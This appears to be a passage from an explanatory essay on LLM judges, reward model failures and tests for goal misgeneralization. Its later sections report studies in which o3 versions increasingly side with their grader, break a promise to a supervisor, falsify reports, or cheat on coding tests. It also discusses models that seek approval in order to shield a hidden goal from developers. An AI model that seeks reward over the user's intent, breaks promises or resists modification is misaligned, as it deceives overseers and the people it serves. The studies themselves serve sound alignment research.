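where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 votes. However many similar judges one added, the number could not exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that even 32 judges gave only about two effective votes by this measure.

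Better models don't necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. But Li and colleagues found that in panels of five or seven judges, replacing up to two of the strongest models with weaker but less similar ones made the panel's errors 25 to 56 percent more diverse by their measure and slightly improved its accuracy.

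These studies used text, so the numbers may differ for video. In the coin game, correlated errors are only part of the problem. Suppose two judges both have the pass rates in the first table, and an attempt counts as a success only if both pass it. If their errors on each type of outcome were independent, the agents would score 40 and 47 percent, a gap of 7 points. If their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's models, the gap would be 5 points. Neither gap is close to 37 points, because both judges still pass far too many runs to the wall.

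A second judge is more useful for choosing which attempts people should label, because when two judges disagree about whether the agent succeeded, at least one is wrong. Judges can also agree and be wrong. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time, so people should also label a random sample of the attempts on which the judges agree.

### What remains possible without a simulator

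| Method | Main cost | On real robots | On open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the true outcome | Writing a rule for success | Where sensors or a ruler can measure it | Rarely |
| Human labels for each agent | People's time | Yes | Yes, if people agree on success |
| Scripted rollouts | Staging each outcome in each scene | Yes, by remote control | Only for clear, known kinds of failure |
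| Separate views | Control over both inputs | Partly, with separate cameras | Only if the judge can do without the changed details |
| A second judge | More computing | Yes, to select attempts for labelling | Yes, to select attempts for labelling |

On real robots, a physical measurement can often replace the simulator's record. In Luo and colleagues' robot trials, a success meant opening the middle drawer by at least 6 centimetres, and a wrong-object failure meant pulling the upper drawer more than 2 centimetres beyond its marked starting position. The team ran the competing policies in random order within each round so that gradual changes in the robot or room would affect each policy about equally. They also chose their main comparison before the first trial.

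In robot experiments, researchers can still test the judge separately. They can steer the robot by remote control to open the wrong drawer, then repeat this under each lighting condition and camera angle. They can also use software to alter the images the robot's policy receives while a separate camera gives the judge its usual view. But they can't replay exactly the same physical attempt with the furniture moved.

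There are fewer ways to measure success on open-ended tasks, such as tidying a room. No sensor measures tidiness, and a scripted failure covers only the kinds of mess that someone thought to create. People can label the results, but Lee, Zeng and colleagues' correction assumes that the labelers agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. When they don't, Li and colleagues estimate the spread of human opinion, for example that 60 percent of people would call the room tidy. Experimenters could then compare agents by the share of people who would approve of their work, though this wouldn't show whether any particular attempt succeeded.

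## Do these tests carry over to language models graded by language models?

Most of the experimental design carries over to language models, with prompts and tasks taking the place of levels. The agent is the language model in training, and its behaviour is the text it writes or the calls it makes to software tools. The judge is either a reward model, which is usually a language model fine-tuned to score text, or a general model with grading instructions in its prompt.

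Suppose a company trains a model to answer questions about documents, and every training document contains the answer. The intended goal is to report what the document says, but the model might learn the proxy goal of giving a confident answer with a quotation attached. To tell which goal it learned, experimenters can ask about something the document doesn't cover. A model with the intended goal would say that the document doesn't cover it, while a model with the proxy goal would invent an answer. A model could also invent an answer because it can't tell that the document lacks one, so the experimenters can ask it separately whether the document covers the question.

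The judge can fail on this prompt much as it did with the moved coin, by accepting an invented answer because it resembles the correct answers from training. Changing one thing at a time is also harder in text. Moving the cheese doesn't change the maze's walls, but deleting the paragraph with the answer also shortens the document and may make other parts harder to follow.

Doing whatever the judge rates highly is also a more realistic proxy goal for a language model than for a small game-playing network, because the language model was trained on a lot of text about how people train and grade models. If it correctly predicts the judge's ratings, pursuing this goal earns full reward on every training task.

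### How well do reward models score unfamiliar text?

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately. They gave a reward model pairs of summaries and checked how often it scored the better one higher. They then machine-translated the original texts (the prompts), the summaries (the responses) or both into French, Spanish and German. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

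| Text in a new language | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Original text (the prompt) | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Summaries (the responses) | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing would score 50 percent, so translating the summaries reduced the model's advantage over guessing by about 30 percent, while translating the prompts reduced it by only 9 percent.

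In the coin game, the prompt would be the level and the response would be the agent's behaviour. The result suggests that a judge may work better on new tasks than on new ways of answering, and training can produce new ways of answering even if the tasks stay the same. But the result comes from one reward model and one kind of change, and the translation software may also have obscured the differences that made one summary better than the other.

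LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. When they changed a few words in the responses, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. When they changed many words, its confidence fell too. An experimenter could therefore use low confidence to detect gibberish, but not slightly odd answers, which a trained model is more likely to produce.

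The team tried another warning signal, called the energy score:

S = −log(exp(r₀) + exp(r₁)),

where r₀ and r₁ are the rewards for the two responses. It is high when both rewards are low. Its AUROC for telling translated summaries from the originals was 0.73, and for translated prompts it was 0.63. That is too weak to decide which verdicts to trust, and two familiar but bad answers could also produce a high score.

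How a reward model computes its score also affects which changes it can handle. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds that can share the same starting model, training data and training objective. An explicit reward model adds a final layer that turns the network's internal representation of the text, a vector h, into a score:

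r = u · h.

An implicit reward model instead measures how much more likely the response y to a prompt x has become since training began:

r = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where π is the trained language model, π_ref is usually the model it started from, and β is a constant.

The researchers trained explicit and implicit models on preferences between chatbot answers, using six language models and three runs for each. The explicit models did better when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, the implicit models did as well or better. These comparisons count how often each kind was more accurate, treating differences of up to 1 percentage point as ties, so they don't show how accurate either kind was.

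According to Razin and colleagues, implicit models depend more on the exact words of an answer than explicit models do. Training an implicit model to prefer an answer makes those words more likely, which may not raise the reward for another answer with the same meaning and can even lower it. An explicit model works from the internal representation, which can be similar for both answers. The main conclusions about explicit models also held for judges that are asked whether a response is good, with the probability of "Yes" used as the reward.

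If the held-out prompts in a misgeneralization test lead the agent to phrase its answers differently, an implicit reward model may score equally good answers lower.

Razin and colleagues tested another explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to produce correct answers as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle in which a valid route visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model scored the valid route higher in 99.3 percent of new pairs, compared with 98.0 percent for the explicit model, but it could not produce any valid routes.

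They also proved that an implicit model can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one while making correct answers at most exp(δ/β) times as likely as before. If δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7. A model that used to find a correct answer once in a million attempts would still almost never find one, even if it scored every correct answer above every wrong one. This makes GPT-4's ability to judge mazes it couldn't solve less surprising.

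### A reward model in place of the truth

Most writing tasks have no equivalent of the game program that records whether the agent touched the coin. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) instead treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. They used the large model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then used the smaller models to supply the reward for training a language model.

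As training went on, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the true gain under reinforcement learning roughly followed

gain = d(α − β log d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here d measures how far the agent has moved from its starting policy π₀, using the same KL term as in the drawer task, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start.

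In such an experiment, the large model's scores define the goal, so they can't be wrong, even on unfamiliar prompts. The large model could therefore supply the reward in the true-reward arms of a four-arm experiment and score the final test in every arm. The results would show what happens when a small judge's scores differ from a large one's, but not which mistakes both models make about human preferences.

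### Testing with the same judge or a stronger one

Researchers who want to build a better model, rather than study the judge, have to choose which grader scores the final test. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) validates its model on held-out items with the same judge used in training, and acknowledges that the judge's independent reliability is unmeasured. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a stronger grader that took no part in training.

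Scoring the model's answers to new items with the same judge used in training shows whether its improvement by that judge's standard extends beyond the training prompts. This can reveal that the model has only memorised good answers to those prompts. But if the model has learned to attach impressive quotations to invented answers, and the judge gives high scores to such answers, the model will score high on the new items too.

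A stronger grader can catch this if it checks the quotations. Suppose training raises the model's score by 15 points according to the training judge, but only 9 according to the stronger grader. Since each measured gain is the true gain plus the change in that judge's error,

15 − 9 = (change in training judge's error) − (change in stronger grader's error).

The 6-point difference would be a good estimate of how far the model exploited the training judge if the stronger grader's errors had stayed the same. If the true gain was only 4 points, the training judge overstated it by 11 and the stronger grader by 5. Comparing the two graders can't reveal the 5 points of error they share, and language models often share errors. Experimenters could detect these errors with human labels on a random sample, and use the same labels to correct either judge's scores.

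The stronger grader can also score attempts from throughout training. As in the coin game, experimenters need these scores to tell whether the reward was bad or the agent learned the goal badly.

Neither practice is good at detecting a model whose goal is to get high scores from its judge. Such a model would score well with the training judge, and it might also score well with a stronger grader if it could predict which answers that grader would rate highly.

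### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader rewards helpful answers, a model whose goal is to please the grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to help the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the agent that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. In the paper, a grader is any process that scores a model, such as a reward model or an automated check like a set of unit tests. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

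The obvious test is to mention the grader's preferences in the prompt. In one trial, a user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also included a stray block of text showing a grader that rewarded even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training answered 4. But capable models may disbelieve such text or recognise it as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a model whose answer looked loyal to the user, although it had reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

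Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but never how AI models responded, so a model couldn't copy behaviour it had read about.

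The documents need to describe two parties with opposite preferences. In early experiments, the team taught models about only one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. The change therefore didn't show whom the model was trying to please.

With two copies, the measure is

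grader gap = rate(double quotes when the grader wants double and the leadership wants single) − rate(double quotes when the grader wants single and the leadership wants double).

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, and one that always follows the leadership has a gap of −1. A model that ignores both has a gap of 0, even if it often uses double quotes, because it uses them equally often in both conditions. For its main results, the team converted the rates to log-odds, because a feature that already appears in nearly every answer can't become much more common.

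The researchers applied this test to four saved versions of o3 from one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, the leadership and EU law. This required 36 fine-tuned models for each version of o3.

Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, averaged over 14 coding tests. Preferences between the other parties changed much less. If later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents, those preferences should have shifted more. The trend was clear on short programming problems, but weaker and mixed on programming tasks with ethical dilemmas and on a set of longer exercises.

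A second experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, then complete a programming task that required that tool. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing at all costs and the leadership wanted honesty. The other condition swapped the two preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

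| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. In the promise test, the gaps between the rates are more meaningful than the low rates themselves, because exposure to so much text about honesty seems to have made the models more honest in general. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate.

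### Why this test doesn't need an accurate judge

The grader described in the invented documents never scores anything. The researchers can count quotation marks or check which tools the model used, and they give both copies the same tasks. The gap between the copies therefore can't come from a judge misreading unfamiliar answers.

Højmark and colleagues keep the tasks the same and change the agent's belief, so their test also avoids a difficulty with moving the coin. When experimenters move the coin, they change the environment and have to guess what the agent believes about it.

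The results now depend on the fine-tuning changing the intended beliefs and little else. To check this, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test with short Python problems correctly identified whom each model had learned to please, but on the other three tests, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader.

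The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader. That is plausible, but a method that exaggerates the grader's influence would give the same result. Changes between versions of one model are safer evidence, since the same documents should exaggerate it by a similar amount in each version.

Another check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had independently trained to cheat on programming tests. On short Python problems, the average grader gap for one of the coding styles rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. This fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

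The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training is limited, because it comes from one run of one model and mostly from short tasks. The trend may not appear on every measure, since on other tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader at similar rates, in 39 to 42 percent of attempts. The study also does not separate the effects of language-model judges from those of automated checks, so its results support a claim about reinforcement learning more than one about pretrained judges.

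*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project by a LessWrong user, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. It found no such effect. This may be because Olmo's training didn't encourage reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that a null result on a new model might only reflect a poor setup.

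### Would more varied training help?

Placing coins and cheese in more varied positions made agents in the games more likely to learn the intended goal. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, suggests that more varied training could encourage language models to seek reward. Its mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, and seeking reward is one of them.

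A LessWrong post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis. Enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is rare at the start. The boundary between cases where it dominates and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of starting frequency against variety.

A rough calculation shows where such a line can come from. Suppose training is spread evenly over E kinds of task. In each kind, the model can earn full reward through a habit that works only there, which it tries with probability p. It can also earn full reward by working out what the grader wants, which it tries with probability q. Training strengthens whatever the model tries successfully. The habit gets practice only when its own kind of task comes up, so at first it grows at a rate proportional to p/E. Working out what the grader wants gets practice in every task, so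 it grows at a rate proportional to q. It grows faster if

q > p/E, or equivalently E > p/q.

If the model tries the habit once in 100 attempts and thinks about the grader once in 10,000, reward-seeking has the advantage when there are more than 100 kinds of task. The boundary is E = p/q, where E is the number of kinds of task, p is how often the model tries the habit, and q is how often it thinks about the grader. For any fixed p, this boundary is a straight line on a log-log plot of E against q.

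This argument explains why variety should weaken narrow habits, but it applies equally to general strategies other than reward-seeking. Doing what the user asked also works in most tasks, and so does being good at arithmetic. To predict whether reward-seeking will beat helpfulness, we need to know which of the two the model tries more often at first and which earns more reward when they conflict.

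In the mazes, the true reward favoured the intended goal in such conflicts. For a language model, the grader's verdict is the reward. When the grader gives a high score to an answer the user wouldn't want, the reward-seeking model gets more reward than the model with the intended goal, and otherwise the two get the same. Højmark and colleagues make this argument when they warn that more varied training may not remove reward-seeking. Searching for tasks with high regret wouldn't help either, because a model that always gives the answer the grader scores highest has no regret by the grader's scores.

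One weakness in this argument is that a reward-seeking model has to guess correctly what the grader rewards. Designers could include prompts with misleading hints, such as a note that the grader rewards even numbers when it rewards odd ones. A model would then lose reward by following the note instead of doing what the user asked. If hints were often wrong and the real grader was nearly always right, doing the task might be the easiest way to earn reward. But the model might also learn to ignore planted notes and get better at predicting what the real grader rewards.

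The prediction is consistent with the results from the games, because the two concern different kinds of variety. The coin agent improved when the reward was correct and some training levels separated the coin from the wall. But adding more kinds of language task may not add any cases where the grader penalises reward-seeking. The trend in o3 doesn't test the prediction, because the later versions had more training, rather than more varied training with the same amount of computing.

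Even a large grader gap wouldn't fully identify the model's goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible. For example, one model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, while another might seek approval to keep its developers from changing some other goal it has. Both would follow the grader in Højmark and colleagues' tests. The second model would have no reason to keep pleasing the grader if the grader could no longer affect the model's future.
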